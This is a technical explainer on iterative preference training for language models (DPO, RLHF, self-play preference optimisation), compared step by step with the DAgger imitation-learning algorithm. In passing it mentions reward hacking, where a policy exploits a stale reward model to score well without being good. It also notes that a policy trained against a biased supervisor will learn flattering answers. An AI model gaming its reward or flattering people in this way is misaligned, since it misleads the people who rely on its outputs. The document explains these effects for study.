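# Iterative on-policy preference learning: self-play preference optimisation as a counterpart of DAgger

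## Preference training and its offline form

In preference training, a language model learns from judgements that one answer is better than another. This stage follows pretraining, where the model learns to predict text, and supervised fine-tuning, where it learns to imitate written answers to instructions. Preference training is appealing partly because relative judgements of quality are often easier to collect than expert demonstrations, as Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023) point out in *Direct Preference Optimization*.

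Iterative on-policy preference learning carries out preference training in rounds. In each round, the current model answers a set of prompts, a supervisor compares the answers, and a supervised learning step fits the next model to the comparisons. This loop has the same structure as DAgger, an older algorithm for teaching a machine to imitate an expert. The iterative method grew out of a simpler, offline procedure, in which developers collect the comparisons once and train on them until they are satisfied. The offline version already contains most of the loop's mathematics.

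### Policies, labels and the preference function

A language model takes a prompt $x$ and produces a response $y$ one token (a word or a piece of a word) at a time. In reinforcement learning a rule for choosing actions is a policy, and the preference literature borrows the term. Here the policy $\pi$ is the model in training, seen as a probability distribution over whole responses to a prompt. Liu, Fang and colleagues (2025), in *A Survey of Direct Preference Optimization*, write it as a product over tokens:

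$$\pi(y \mid x) = \prod_t \pi(y_t \mid y_{<t}, x)$$

The logarithm of this product is a sum, so we can compute the log-probability of any given response by running the model over it once and adding up the terms. There are too many possible responses to list them all.

A preference label records a prompt, two responses, and which of the two the supervisor preferred. The supervisor may be a person, a second language model, or a model trained to predict human choices. Supervisors are inconsistent, so theorists model each label as a biased coin toss. The preference function $P(y \succ y' \mid x)$ is the probability that the supervisor prefers $y$ to $y'$ for prompt $x$. If it equals 0.8, about eight labels in ten will favour $y$, and the probability that the supervisor prefers $y'$ is 0.2.

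Most methods add an assumption about where $P$ comes from. The Bradley-Terry model, a statistical model of paired comparisons from 1952, supposes that every response has a hidden numerical reward $r(x, y)$ and that only the difference between two rewards matters:

$$P(y \succ y' \mid x) = \sigma\big(r(x,y) - r(x,y')\big), \qquad \sigma(z) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}$$

The logistic function $\sigma$ turns any number into a probability. Equal rewards give 0.5, a lead of 1 gives 0.73 and a lead of 2 gives 0.88. Adding the same constant to the reward of every response to a prompt changes none of these probabilities, and the derivation below relies on this. Under this assumption, no set of rewards can reproduce cyclic preferences, where A is preferred to B, B to C and C to A.

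### Reward model first, reinforcement learning second

The older recipe, reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), works in two stages. Developers start from a model that has been through supervised fine-tuning, sample two responses from it for each prompt, and have people mark the better one. They then fit a reward model $r_\phi$, typically a copy of the language model with an extra layer that outputs a single number. For a preferred response $y_w$ and a rejected response $y_l$, fitting means minimising

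$$-\log \sigma\big(r_\phi(x, y_w) - r_\phi(x, y_l)\big)$$

averaged over the dataset. This is ordinary maximum likelihood under the Bradley-Terry model.

In the second stage the policy learns to produce responses that score highly, with a penalty for moving too far from where it started. The penalty is the Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence, the average log-ratio of two probabilities when the responses come from the first distribution:

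$$D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}) = \sum_y \pi(y \mid x)\, \log \frac{\pi(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y \mid x)}$$

It is zero when the two distributions agree and positive otherwise. If the reference policy $\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}$ splits evenly between two responses and the new policy gives them 90 and 10 per cent, the divergence is about 0.37. The full objective is then

$$\max_\pi \; \mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi}\big[r_\phi(x, y)\big] - \beta\, D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\mathrm{ref}})$$

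averaged over prompts. The reference policy is usually the fine-tuned model itself, and the coefficient $\beta$ sets the price of leaving it. Rafailov and colleagues give two reasons for the penalty. It keeps the policy among the kinds of response on which the reward model is accurate, and it stops the policy from collapsing onto a few high-scoring answers.

Text consists of discrete tokens, so developers cannot directly differentiate the reward through the sampling step. They usually use proximal policy optimisation (PPO), a reinforcement learning algorithm that samples responses, scores them, and makes limited adjustments to the policy. PPO works, but it needs an additional network to estimate expected reward, as Liu and colleagues note, on top of the policy, the reference policy and the reward model. The policy must also generate text throughout training.

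### Four steps to the DPO loss

Direct preference optimisation (DPO), the method that Rafailov and colleagues introduced, keeps the objective above and removes both the separate reward model and the reinforcement learning. The argument starts by solving the objective on paper. For one prompt, dividing by $-\beta$ turns the maximisation into the minimisation of

$$\mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi}\left[\log \frac{\pi(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y \mid x)\, \exp(r(x,y)/\beta)}\right]$$

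The denominator is almost a probability distribution, except that it does not sum to one. Dividing it by its sum, $Z(x) = \sum_y \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y \mid x) \exp(r(x,y)/\beta)$, repairs that, and the quantity to minimise becomes a KL divergence minus $\log Z(x)$. Since $Z(x)$ does not depend on $\pi$, the best choice is the policy that brings the divergence to zero:

$$\pi^*(y \mid x) = \frac{1}{Z(x)}\, \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y \mid x)\, \exp\!\left(\frac{r(x,y)}{\beta}\right)$$

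The optimal policy is the reference policy with each response's probability reweighted by the exponential of its reward divided by $\beta$. Suppose there are only two responses, the reference policy gives each a probability of 50 per cent, and the first has a reward higher by 1. With $\beta = 0.5$, the optimal policy favours the first response by $e^2$ to 1, which gives it a probability of about 88 per cent. With $\beta = 0.1$, the odds are about 22,000 to 1.

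This formula is of little direct use, because $Z(x)$ is a sum over every possible response. It can, however, be turned round. Taking logarithms and solving for the reward gives

$$r(x,y) = \beta \log \frac{\pi^*(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y \mid x)} + \beta \log Z(x)$$

so the reward of a response equals $\beta$ times the change in its log-probability, plus a term that is the same for every response to the prompt.

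Here the Bradley-Terry assumption pays off. It needs only the difference between two rewards, and in the difference the intractable term cancels:

$$P(y \succ y' \mid x) = \sigma\!\left(\beta \log \frac{\pi^*(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y \mid x)} - \beta \log \frac{\pi^*(y' \mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y' \mid x)}\right)$$

The two-response example confirms this. With $\beta = 0.5$, the log-probability of the better response rose by 0.57 and that of the worse one fell by 1.43. These changes differ by 2, and multiplying by $\beta$ gives 1, the reward difference in the example.

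The last step replaces the unknown $\pi^*$ with the trainable policy $\pi_\theta$ and fits it to the labels by maximum likelihood:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{DPO}} = -\log \sigma\!\left(\beta \log \frac{\pi_\theta(y_w \mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_w \mid x)} - \beta \log \frac{\pi_\theta(y_l \mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_l \mid x)}\right)$$

averaged over the dataset. This is the reward-model loss again, with the policy's own log-ratios standing in for the reward. Rafailov and colleagues prove that, under mild assumptions, the substitution loses nothing: for any reward function some policy represents it, up to a constant for each prompt, and such constants affect neither the preferences nor the optimum.

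The exact statements concern the minimum of the loss, which training on a finite dataset may not reach. The guarantee is weaker when training falls short of that minimum. Lanchantin, Chen and colleagues (2025) note in *Bridging Offline and Online Reinforcement Learning for LLMs* that no theorem relates a given fall in the DPO loss to a given rise in expected reward.

### What one gradient step does

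Call the quantity inside $\sigma$ the margin, $m$. For a single pair, the gradient of the loss is

$$-\beta\, \sigma(-m)\, \big[\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y_w \mid x) - \nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y_l \mid x)\big]$$

A step against this gradient raises the log-probability of the preferred response and lowers that of the rejected response, with both changes weighted by $\sigma(-m)$. At the start of training the policy equals the reference policy, so the margin $m$ is 0, the weight is 0.5 and the loss is $\log 2$, about 0.69.

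If $\beta = 0.1$ and, some steps later, the preferred response has gained 5 units of log-probability while the rejected one has lost 15, the margin is 2. The loss has then fallen to 0.13 and the weight to 0.12. If the policy had moved the same distance in the wrong direction, the weight would be 0.88, more than seven times as large. Pairs that the policy ranks wrongly therefore dominate the updates. When Rafailov and colleagues tried a version without this weighting, the model could degenerate.

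The loss depends only on the margin. If the preferred response loses 5 units and the rejected one loses 25, the margin is again 2 and the loss is again 0.13, although both responses are now less likely than before. In his textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Lambert (2025) describes this as a common outcome of DPO training and calls it preference displacement. Probabilities must sum to one, so the probability that the two responses lose goes to other responses, possibly ones absent from the dataset. Lambert considers the practical effect poorly understood, but he lists displacement as one possible reason why training on fresh samples can do better.

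### Three ways to supply the pairs

The DPO loss does not depend on which model wrote the two responses, so developers can choose how closely the data should follow the policy. *Direct Nash Optimization* (Rosset, Cheng and colleagues, 2024) distinguishes three regimes.

In offline training, the dataset is collected beforehand and the algorithm samples no new responses. DPO in its original form is offline. Developers are meant to sample both responses from the reference policy, so that the pairs at least match the model's starting point, but they often reuse public datasets, which match it less closely. For their summarisation experiments, Rafailov and colleagues used human preferences over the output of a different, though similarly trained, model. For dialogue, they used 170,000 conversations whose responses came from an unknown model, and they fine-tuned a substitute reference policy on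 the preferred responses to reduce the mismatch.

At the other extreme, fully on-policy training generates responses with the latest policy, updates on them immediately, and then discards them. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) describes the DPO version, which samples several responses per prompt from the current policy, scores them with a reward model, pairs the highest-scoring response with the lowest, applies the DPO loss, and starts again with new samples.

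Batched on-policy training lies between the two. The policy answers a full dataset of prompts, the supervisor labels the answers, and training may pass over that batch several times before the next round of sampling. The reference policy may also change between rounds. *Is On-Policy Data always the Best Choice* (2025) resets it to the current policy at the start of every round, while Lanchantin and colleagues hold it fixed in some runs and update it in others.

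The difference between on-policy and offline training is a matter of degree. Lanchantin and colleagues measure it by the number of updates $s$ between refreshes of the model that generates responses. Training is fully on-policy at $s = 1$ and offline at $s = \infty$, and they also test 5, 10 and 100. Other papers use "on-policy" more loosely. *What Matters in Data for DPO?* (2025) counts pairs from a recent checkpoint as on-policy, though it generates them all before training begins. Rosset and colleagues concede that their "batched on-policy" method also trains on responses from a stronger teacher model.

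### Why a fixed dataset goes stale

With unlimited comparisons covering every possible response, and a supervisor whose preferences fit the Bradley-Terry model, minimising the loss would lead to $\pi^*$ whatever the source of the responses, so there would be no need to refresh the data. A finite dataset, however, can miss kinds of response that become common during training. Suppose the starting model gives a certain kind of answer once in 10,000 samples. A dataset of 1,000 pairs sampled from it contains 2,000 responses, and the chance that at least one is of that kind is about 18 per cent. If training then shifts the policy until it gives this kind of answer half the time, half of the policy's output is of a kind the supervisor has probably never judged.

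In *Coverage Improvement and Fast Convergence of On-policy Preference Learning*, Kim, Yun and colleagues (2026) prove that, in the worst case, no offline method using $n$ pairs from the starting policy can estimate the target policy's parameters with an error that shrinks faster than in proportion to $\sqrt{C/n}$. $C$ is larger when the starting policy is a poorer source of the responses that the target policy would give, and it can grow exponentially with the distance between the two policies. Halving the error thus takes four times as many pairs, and the number needed may already be enormous. The proof assumes Bradley-Terry preferences and a simple class of policies, so it does not predict how large the error will be for a real language model.

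Two-stage RLHF also has this problem. PPO draws fresh responses throughout training, but these help only as far as the reward model scores them reliably, and that model is fitted to old comparisons. Rosset and colleagues warn that rewards from such a model quickly become "stale" as the policy shifts, which allows reward hacking, where the policy finds responses that score well without being good.

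It is still unclear how much staleness matters in practice. Lanchantin and colleagues found that offline DPO performed much worse than the refreshed versions, but Lambert reports that two recent open models, Olmo 3 and SmolLM 3, were trained on pairs written by other models. Their developers took the preferred responses from a large Qwen model and the rejected ones from a very small one, on the theory that the contrast between the two responses matters more than which models wrote them. Lambert still recommends that most practitioners start with offline training on synthetic preferences, because it is simple and allows quick experiments.

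Developers use fixed datasets mainly because human labels are expensive and slow to collect. An AI supervisor removes much of that obstacle by labelling new responses during training. Developers can then choose each batch based on the current policy, and must decide which responses the supervisor should compare next.

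## DAgger and the preference loop modelled on it

Robotics researchers met the problem of stale data before language model developers did. In imitation learning, a program learns a task by copying an expert. For example, it might learn to predict a driver's steering from camera images. The recordings show only the situations that a competent driver gets into, but once the program drives, its mistakes take it into others. DAgger deals with this by letting the program drive and asking the expert to label the situations it reaches.

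### Behaviour cloning and its worst case

Behaviour cloning treats imitation as ordinary supervised learning. The developer records what the expert observed (the state) and did (the action), then fits a policy that predicts the action from the state.

Suppose that the task lasts $T$ steps and that each step costs between 0 and 1. Let $J(\pi)$ be the expected total cost of policy $\pi$, and let $\pi^*$ be the expert's policy. Let $\varepsilon$ be the cloned policy's error rate on the expert's states: the probability that it picks a different action from the expert, averaged over the $T$ steps. Ross, Gordon and Bagnell (2010), in *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning*, give the guarantee as

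$$J(\pi) \le J(\pi^*) + T^2\varepsilon$$

For $T = 100$ and $\varepsilon = 0.01$, the bound allows an extra cost of 100, which is the most any policy can incur in 100 steps, so the bound rules nothing out. No proof can tighten the bound in general, because some problems reach it. For example, a policy that always errs at the first step and never again on the expert's path has an average error of 0.01 over 100 steps. If the learner cannot recover from that first error, it incurs the full cost at every step.

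Errors do almost as much harm when they fall evenly across the steps. Ross and colleagues cite a sequence-prediction problem in which the learner trains with the correct previous output as its input, but has to use its own previous output at test time. The expected number of mistakes is

$$\frac{T}{2} - \frac{1-(1-2\varepsilon)^{T+1}}{4\varepsilon} + \frac{1}{2}$$

With the same $T$ and $\varepsilon$ this comes to about 29, whereas we would expect 1 from the training error. The formula fits a sequence made up of two symbols, in which one mistake makes every later output wrong until another mistake reverses it. Language models face a similar mismatch, because in supervised fine-tuning they predict each token from text that somebody else wrote, but in use they continue from their own.

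### DAgger line by line

DAgger stands for Dataset Aggregation. The algorithm runs as follows:

1. Start with an empty dataset $\mathcal{D}$ and any initial policy $\hat\pi_1$.
2. In round $i$, let the learner $\hat\pi_i$ perform the task and record the states it visits.
3. Ask the expert which action it would have taken in each of those states.
4. Add these pairs of states and expert actions to $\mathcal{D}$, alongside the pairs from all earlier rounds.
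5. Fit the next policy, $\hat\pi_{i+1}$, to the whole of $\mathcal{D}$.
6. After $N$ rounds, return the policy that does best on validation data.

The expert labels the states that the learner reaches by its own actions. If the learner drifts towards the edge of the track, the dataset gains examples of how to steer back, which are rare in a good driver's own laps.

Early learners can be so poor that they visit states that will not matter later. The algorithm can therefore mix the two policies during step 2, with the expert in control a fraction $\beta_i$ of the time. The average of these fractions must tend to zero over the rounds. Ross and colleagues found that the simplest schedule, in which the expert is in control in round one and the learner from then on, often worked best.

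Ross, Gordon and Bagnell tested DAgger on a kart-racing game, *Super Tux Kart*, using a track that floats in space, where a kart can fall off at any point. A human expert supplied the steering labels, and each round added one lap, or about 1,000 data points. Behaviour cloning did not improve with more laps, because the expert's laps were very similar. DAgger's kart almost never fell after five rounds and never fell after fifteen. An earlier iterative method, which gradually mixes new policies into old ones, still fell about twice a lap after twenty rounds.

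In a second game, *Super Mario Bros.*, the expert was a planning program with full access to the game's internal state. It could label 5,000 data points a round, much as an AI supervisor can label new responses in preference training. The cloned policy often got stuck against obstacles because the planner always jumped from some distance away, so its demonstrations never showed what to do next to an obstacle. DAgger's policy also got stuck, but the planner labelled those states and the policy learned to get out.

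### The theorem and its two halves

The proof starts with a policy that already has a low error rate $\varepsilon$ on the states that it visits itself. Let $u$ be the most that one wrong action can add to the total cost if the expert takes over immediately afterwards. Then

$$J(\pi) \le J(\pi^*) + uT\varepsilon$$

To see why, suppose the learner controls the first $t$ steps and the expert controls the rest. Moving the handover one step earlier changes only the action at step $t$. The cost changes only if the learner and expert disagree there, and then by at most $u$. Moving the handover from the end of the task to the beginning replaces the learner with the expert at every step, and the changes add up to at most $uT\varepsilon$.

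With $T = 100$, $\varepsilon = 0.01$ and $u = 1$, the bound is 1, compared with 100 for cloning. The value of $u$ is at most 1 if the cost counts disagreements with the expert, and it stays small if the expert can recover from a mistake within a few steps. If a mistake is irreversible, $u$ can be as large as $T$, which makes the bound the same as cloning's.

The rest of the proof shows that DAgger finds a policy with a low error rate on its own states. Here Ross and colleagues treat training as a repeated game. In round $i$ the learner commits to a policy and then pays its loss on the states that this policy visits:

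$$\ell_i(\pi) = \mathbb{E}_{s \sim d_{\hat\pi_i}}\big[\ell(s, \pi)\big]$$

where $d_{\hat\pi_i}$ is the distribution of states under $\hat\pi_i$, and $\ell(s,\pi)$ measures disagreement with the expert in state $s$. Regret is the learner's excess loss over the best fixed policy in hindsight. A no-regret algorithm is one whose average regret, $\gamma_N$, tends to zero as the number of rounds grows. Let $\varepsilon_N$ be the average loss of that best fixed policy. Since the best of the $N$ learners is at least as good as their average,

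$$\min_i \ell_i(\hat\pi_i) \;\le\; \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^N \ell_i(\hat\pi_i) \;\le\; \varepsilon_N + \gamma_N$$

Each learner's loss here is its loss on its own states, which is what the bound with $u$ requires. Apart from a small term for the rounds in which the expert shares control, the result is

$$J(\hat\pi) \le J(\pi^*) + uT(\varepsilon_N + \gamma_N)$$

After a number of rounds roughly proportional to $uT$, the regret term adds at most a constant. The proof is a reduction, so any no-regret algorithm used as a subroutine yields a good imitator.

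The comparison of 100 with 1 assumes the same error rate for both methods, which favours DAgger. Cloning has to fit only the expert's states, whereas $\varepsilon_N$ comes from a single policy that must fit the states of every round, including those that weak early learners reached. A simple model may have a higher error rate on this wider set.

### Why refitting on all the data has no regret

Follow-the-leader is the strategy of choosing the policy that would have done best on all the data so far. For example, suppose that in each round of a game the learner names a number between 0 and 1, an opponent reveals another, and the learner's loss is the squared difference. The leader is the average of the numbers the opponent has revealed so far, so the learner names that average next.

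In round $i$, the new number moves this average by at most $1/i$. The learner's loss is therefore at most $2/i$ higher than if its average had already included the new number. A learner whose average always included the new number would do at least as well as the best fixed number, so the regret is at most the sum of these differences. Over 1,000 rounds the sum is at most about 15, or 0.015 a round, and this per-round average continues to fall with more rounds.

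The argument relies on the loss being strongly convex, meaning that it curves upwards by at least a fixed amount everywhere. The best choice then moves less and less as data accumulate. A linear loss has no curvature, so the best choice can jump from one extreme to the other after a single round, and an opponent can make every jump a mistake. Ross and colleagues used linear models with regularised losses in both games. A neural network's loss is not convex in its parameters, so the theorem can guide work on modern policies, but its guarantee does not apply to them.

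### Counting the cost of a mistake

DAgger treats all disagreements with the expert alike. *Reinforcement and Imitation Learning via Interactive No-Regret Learning* (Ross and Bagnell, 2014) gives the example of learning to drive near a cliff. Once the car has gone over the edge, the expert advises going straight, which is easy to imitate. A learner that minimises disagreement may therefore learn to drive off the cliff.

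Their algorithm, AggreVaTe (Aggregate Values to Imitate), also records costs. The learner drives until a randomly chosen moment and tries some action, then the expert takes over and finishes the task. The dataset stores the expert's cost from that point on, and the next policy learns to choose actions after which the expert would do well. The factor $u$ disappears from the resulting guarantee because the loss already includes the cost of each mistake.

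The method can fail when the expert is far more capable than any policy the learner could represent. Ross and Bagnell imagine a short road between two cliffs and a longer, safe one. The expert drives the short road without difficulty, so the recorded costs are lower there. A learner that cannot steer precisely enough then takes the short road too and falls off.

AggreVaTe is a step towards preference learning because its labels carry information about how well actions turned out. In both AggreVaTe and preference learning, the supervisor's feedback can rank two imperfect actions, while in DAgger both would simply count as wrong.

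### When cloning is good enough

For more than a decade, researchers took the contrast between $T^2$ and $T$ as the main theoretical reason to prefer interactive labels. Foster, Block and Misra (2024), in *Is Behavior Cloning All You Need?*, show that the gap is often smaller. They study cloning with the logarithmic loss, $-\log \pi(a \mid s)$ summed over the steps, which is also the standard loss for training language models on text. If the expert is deterministic and the class of candidate policies $\Pi$ contains it, then with probability at least $1-\delta$ the learner's total reward falls short of the expert's by no more than

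$$\frac{8R\,\log(2|\Pi|/\delta)}{n}$$

where $n$ is the number of demonstrations and $R$ is the largest possible total reward. If every step can earn up to 1, then $R = T$ and the bound grows linearly with the length of the task. With a million candidate policies, 95 per cent confidence and $T = 100$, about 14,000 demonstrations bring the shortfall down to 1. A task twice as long needs twice as many.

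Minimising the logarithmic loss maximises the likelihood of whole demonstrations, so it controls the probability that the learner and expert disagree at least once in a trajectory. That probability is the same whether the learner or the expert is acting, because both pass through identical states until they first disagree. Moving from the expert's states to the learner's therefore does not increase it. The $T^2\varepsilon$ bound still holds when only a policy's average error is known, but log-loss cloning controls the probability of any disagreement, which is a stronger guarantee.

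Foster and colleagues also prove that, without further assumptions about the policies, no interactive method can improve on this linear growth, even where mistakes are easy to recover from. The result depends on all steps sharing one set of parameters, as they do in the transformers behind current language models. If each step has its own parameters, interactive labels can still reduce the number of demonstrations. If the expert is random, as human writers are, the number needed can grow with $T^2$ in the worst case, even with interaction.

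In experiments on a simulated walking robot and an Atari game, the cloned policy's length-adjusted shortfall did not grow as the tasks became longer. Results on text generation were broadly similar but less clear-cut. Foster and colleagues still expect interaction to help in practice, for instance when the learner cannot represent the expert exactly. For language models, then, the quadratic bound alone is a weak reason to expect fresh samples to beat a fixed dataset, and the case has to rest on limited models or limited coverage.

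### DAgger for language-model agents

Li, Qiang and colleagues (2026) study a setting with a limited model in *Revisiting DAgger in the Era of LLM-Agents*. They train small language models to fix bugs in software repositories, a task that takes many turns of searching, editing and running code. The students have 4 and 8 billion parameters, and the teacher is a coding model with 30 billion.

At each turn, a random draw decides whether the student or the teacher acts, with the teacher acting less often as training proceeds. Whoever acts, the teacher writes the action it would have taken, and the student learns to reproduce it. The one difference from the original algorithm is that the student updates on a fresh batch each round instead of refitting on all the data collected so far.

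The table gives the percentage of tasks each model solved on SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark of real bug reports. Li and colleagues could run 466 of its 500 tasks.

| Training method | 4B student | 8B student |
|---|---|---|
| None (starting model) | 11.2 | 7.7 |
| Reinforcement learning on test results | 11.6 | 8.2 |
| Cloning of successful teacher runs | 22.9 | 23.4 |
| On-policy distillation | 23.4 | 26.2 |
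| Student acts first, teacher finishes | 24.5 | 27.3 |
| DAgger-style mixing by turns | 27.3 | 29.8 |

On-policy distillation, the closest competitor, has the student act alone and trains it to match the teacher's token probabilities on the student's own trajectories. DAgger-style training beat it by 3.9 points at 4 billion parameters and by 3.6 at 8 billion. With 466 tasks, each score has a sampling error of about 2 points, so neither gain is conclusive alone, though both are in the same direction. On a separate set of 100 held-out tasks, the gains were 1 and 3 points. The reinforcement learning run used a much smaller set of training tasks, so its low score is weak evidence about that approach in general.

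Li and colleagues also measured the KL divergence between the 4B student's behaviour and the teacher's in states the student had reached itself. With cloning, the divergence fell from about 0.27 to 0.10, then rose to about 0.126 as training went on. With DAgger-style training, it stayed near 0.10. This is what one would expect if cloning had stopped covering the states the student visits.

DAgger requires a teacher that can provide the correct next action, and a correct action is often harder to obtain than a judgement about which of two answers is better.

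### The preference loop

The preference loop keeps DAgger's cycle of sampling, labelling and fitting, but replaces the expert with a supervisor who compares the policy's responses. The loop is iterative DPO if the developer fits the next policy, $\pi_{t+1}$, with the DPO loss and uses the current policy, $\pi_t$, as the reference.

The simplest version of the loop is ranking and fine-tuning, usually called RAFT. The policy writes $K$ responses to a prompt, the supervisor ranks them, and the developer fine-tunes the policy on the best one and discards the rest. RAFT is the preference method closest to DAgger because its fitting step is plain imitation, but the policy imitates the best of its own responses instead of an expert's.

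If the supervisor ranks consistently and the policy fits the chosen responses perfectly, then with $K = 4$ the chance that the best of four samples falls in the top tenth of the policy's original output is $1 - 0.9^4$, or about 34 per cent. After another round it is $1 - 0.9^{16}$, about 81 per cent, and after a third it exceeds 99 per cent. The policy improves quickly, but its responses lose variety just as quickly because nothing in the recipe preserves it. The selection step also cannot add a kind of response that the policy never produces.

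The two loops correspond part by part:

| | DAgger | Preference loop |
|---|---|---|
| Who acts | The learner, sometimes sharing control with the expert | The current policy |
| Who labels | An expert who can perform the task | A supervisor who can judge the results |
| What a label contains | The right action in one state | Which of two responses is better |
| What the developer fits | A predictor of the expert's actions | A policy that gives preferred responses more probability than the previous policy did |
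| What carries over to the next round | All labelled data | The previous policy, and in most variants not its data |
| What theory guarantees | A cost close to the expert's | For idealised updates, an average policy that the supervisor prefers at least about half the time to any other |

### Where the resemblance ends

A comparison carries much less information than a correct action. If only one response in a hundred is good, a pair of samples contains a good one about 2 per cent of the time. In the other 98 per cent, the label only ranks two poor answers, whereas an expert would supply a good one every time. DAgger's expert also labels every state, so a task of 100 steps yields 100 labels. A comparison gives at most one bit about two entire responses and does not identify which sentence made the difference.

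In the preference loop, the learning target also changes between rounds. The usual score for a response is its win rate $r_t(y)$, the probability that the supervisor prefers it to a fresh sample from the current policy, so the score changes whenever the policy does. In DAgger, the right action in a given state does not depend on how the learner behaves, so a label from the first round is still correct in later rounds.

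Suppose the supervisor always prefers A to B, B to C and C to A. If the policy gives A 80 per cent of the time and B and C 10 per cent each, the win rates against the policy, with ties counted as half, are 0.50 for A, 0.15 for B and 0.85 for C. Training then shifts the policy towards C. Once it gives C 80 per cent of the time and the others 10 per cent each, the best response is B, with a win rate of 0.85, although it was the worst in the earlier round. The individual comparisons remain true, but the win rates change with the policy, so developers who reuse old pairs need to decide how much weight to give them.

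This is one reason why most variants move in small steps from the previous policy, while DAgger refits on everything. Swamy, Dann and colleagues (2024), in *A Minimaximalist Approach to Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, introduce a method called self-play preference optimisation (SPO), whose idealised update for language models is

$$\pi_{t+1}(y \mid x) \propto \pi_t(y \mid x)\, \exp\big(\eta\, r_t(y)\big)$$

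This is the multiplicative-weights update, and $\eta$ sets the size of the step. If the policy gives two responses equally often and the supervisor always prefers one of them, their win rates are 0.75 and 0.25. Follow-the-leader would give the better response 100 per cent of the time after one update. With $\eta = 1$, the multiplicative-weights update gives it about 62 per cent of the time after one update and about 73 per cent after two.

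The small step also has a theoretical purpose. A policy's expected win rate against a fixed opponent is linear in the probabilities it assigns, and follow-the-leader can fail on linear losses. Multiplicative weights is a no-regret algorithm for such losses, so it can replace follow-the-leader while the structure of DAgger's proof stays the same. Swamy and colleagues likewise present their result as a reduction to no-regret learning, and their loss in round $t$, like DAgger's, depends on samples from that round's policy.

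DAgger's guarantee compares the learner with the expert, so at best it ensures that the learner imitates the expert well. The preference loop instead aims for a minimax winner, a policy that the supervisor prefers at least half the time to every alternative. Such a policy isn't limited by a demonstrator's skill, but the supervisor's judgement completely defines the goal, so if the supervisor likes long or flattering answers, the minimax winner will give them.

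Finally, the loops correct for different kinds of shift. DAgger addresses a change in the learner's inputs. In driving, for example, bad steering leads to unfamiliar camera images. Work on preference training usually treats a whole response as a single action and the prompts as given. Rosset and colleagues, for instance, explicitly exclude changes in the prompts from their analysis. In this setting, the policy has no influence on which prompts arrive, but the set of responses that the supervisor compares changes between rounds. The $T^2\varepsilon$ and $uT\varepsilon$ bounds therefore do not carry over directly. They become relevant only at the level of tokens, where each unfinished response is a state that the policy's earlier choices produced.

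### Cloning, inverse reinforcement learning and self-play

Swamy and colleagues compare preference learning with imitation learning themselves, but they place their own method elsewhere. Their appendix calls DPO and similar offline methods the preference-based analogue of behaviour cloning. They qualify the analogy by noting that cloning uses the expert's data from the beginning, while in offline preference training the mismatch may appear only once training has changed the policy.

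They also list DPO among the methods that suffer from compounding errors, citing the DAgger paper and an example of their own. If a trained policy had a 1 per cent chance, at each token, of leaving the range of responses that its preference pairs covered, about 63 per cent of its 100-token responses would do so at some point. No label would have shaped what it wrote after that. A loop that samples new responses would show these departures to the supervisor in the next round. Foster and colleagues' result is a reason for caution here too, because it shows that offline training need not compound errors when the model is flexible enough and the loss controls whole sequences. Their theorem concerns demonstrations, though, so it does not settle whether the same is true for comparisons.

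Rosset and colleagues cite the DAgger paper, among others, for the warning that reward models become outdated as the policy shifts. Swamy and colleagues found some direct evidence for this in simulated control tasks, where the policy's performance consistently declined when they stopped updating a learned reward model partway through training.

Swamy and colleagues trace SPO itself to a different family of methods, inverse reinforcement learning. These methods infer a reward from the expert's demonstrations, then use reinforcement learning to improve the learner on it. Many alternate between the two steps, looking for a reward that separates the expert's behaviour from the learner's and updating it as the learner changes. Similarly, the practical version of SPO scores each new attempt by its win rate against recent attempts, passes that score as a reward to a standard reinforcement learning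 algorithm, and recomputes the scores as the policy changes.

The preference loop collects labels as DAgger does, with the supervisor labelling what the learner has just done, whereas in inverse reinforcement learning the learner practises by itself and the expert does not comment on its attempts. The update step depends on the method. SPO as Swamy and colleagues ran it resembles inverse reinforcement learning in this step, while later methods that approximate SPO with online versions of DPO, IPO or REBEL are closer to DAgger because they fit the next policy by supervised learning.

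Self-play can also be used to imitate demonstrations directly. Swamy and colleagues distinguish their work from self-play fine-tuning, a 2024 method by Chen and colleagues that applies inverse reinforcement learning to language models as a kind of self-play. That method needs no supervisor to compare responses, because it pairs a demonstration with the previous policy's response to the same prompt and always treats the demonstration as preferred.

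A DPO-style loss on such pairs amounts to adversarial imitation, in which one component learns to tell the learner's output from the expert's and the other learns to make them indistinguishable. The policy's log-ratios act as a reward that separates demonstrations from the previous policy's responses, and the same update moves the policy towards the demonstrations. Training reaches its goal when the policy's responses have the same distribution as the demonstrations and can no longer be separated from them. The learner is again compared with an expert, as in DAgger, but the only feedback on its own responses is that the expert wrote something else.

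## The preference game and why one player suffices

When a supervisor's labels come from several people, their pooled votes can form a cycle even if each person is consistent, and then no reward function fits the labels. Swamy and colleagues designed SPO with this case in mind. They set up a game in which two policies compete for the supervisor's preference, rather than looking for a reward to maximise, and prove that one policy can solve the game by playing against itself.

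### How consistent raters form a cycle

*Statistical Impossibility and Possibility of Aligning LLMs with Human Preferences* (Liu, Long et al., 2025) illustrates the problem with Condorcet's voting paradox. Three equal groups of raters rank three responses from best to worst. The first group ranks them A, B, C, the second B, C, A, and the third C, A, B. Two-thirds of the raters then prefer A to B, two-thirds B to C, and two-thirds C to A. No reward function can agree with all three majorities, because it would have to score A above B, B above C, and C above A.

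Liu and colleagues prove that, if no pair of responses is tied, some set of rewards agrees with every majority exactly when the preferences contain no cycle. These rewards only have to match the direction of each majority, but the Bradley-Terry model must also match its size, so it can fail even when there is no cycle.

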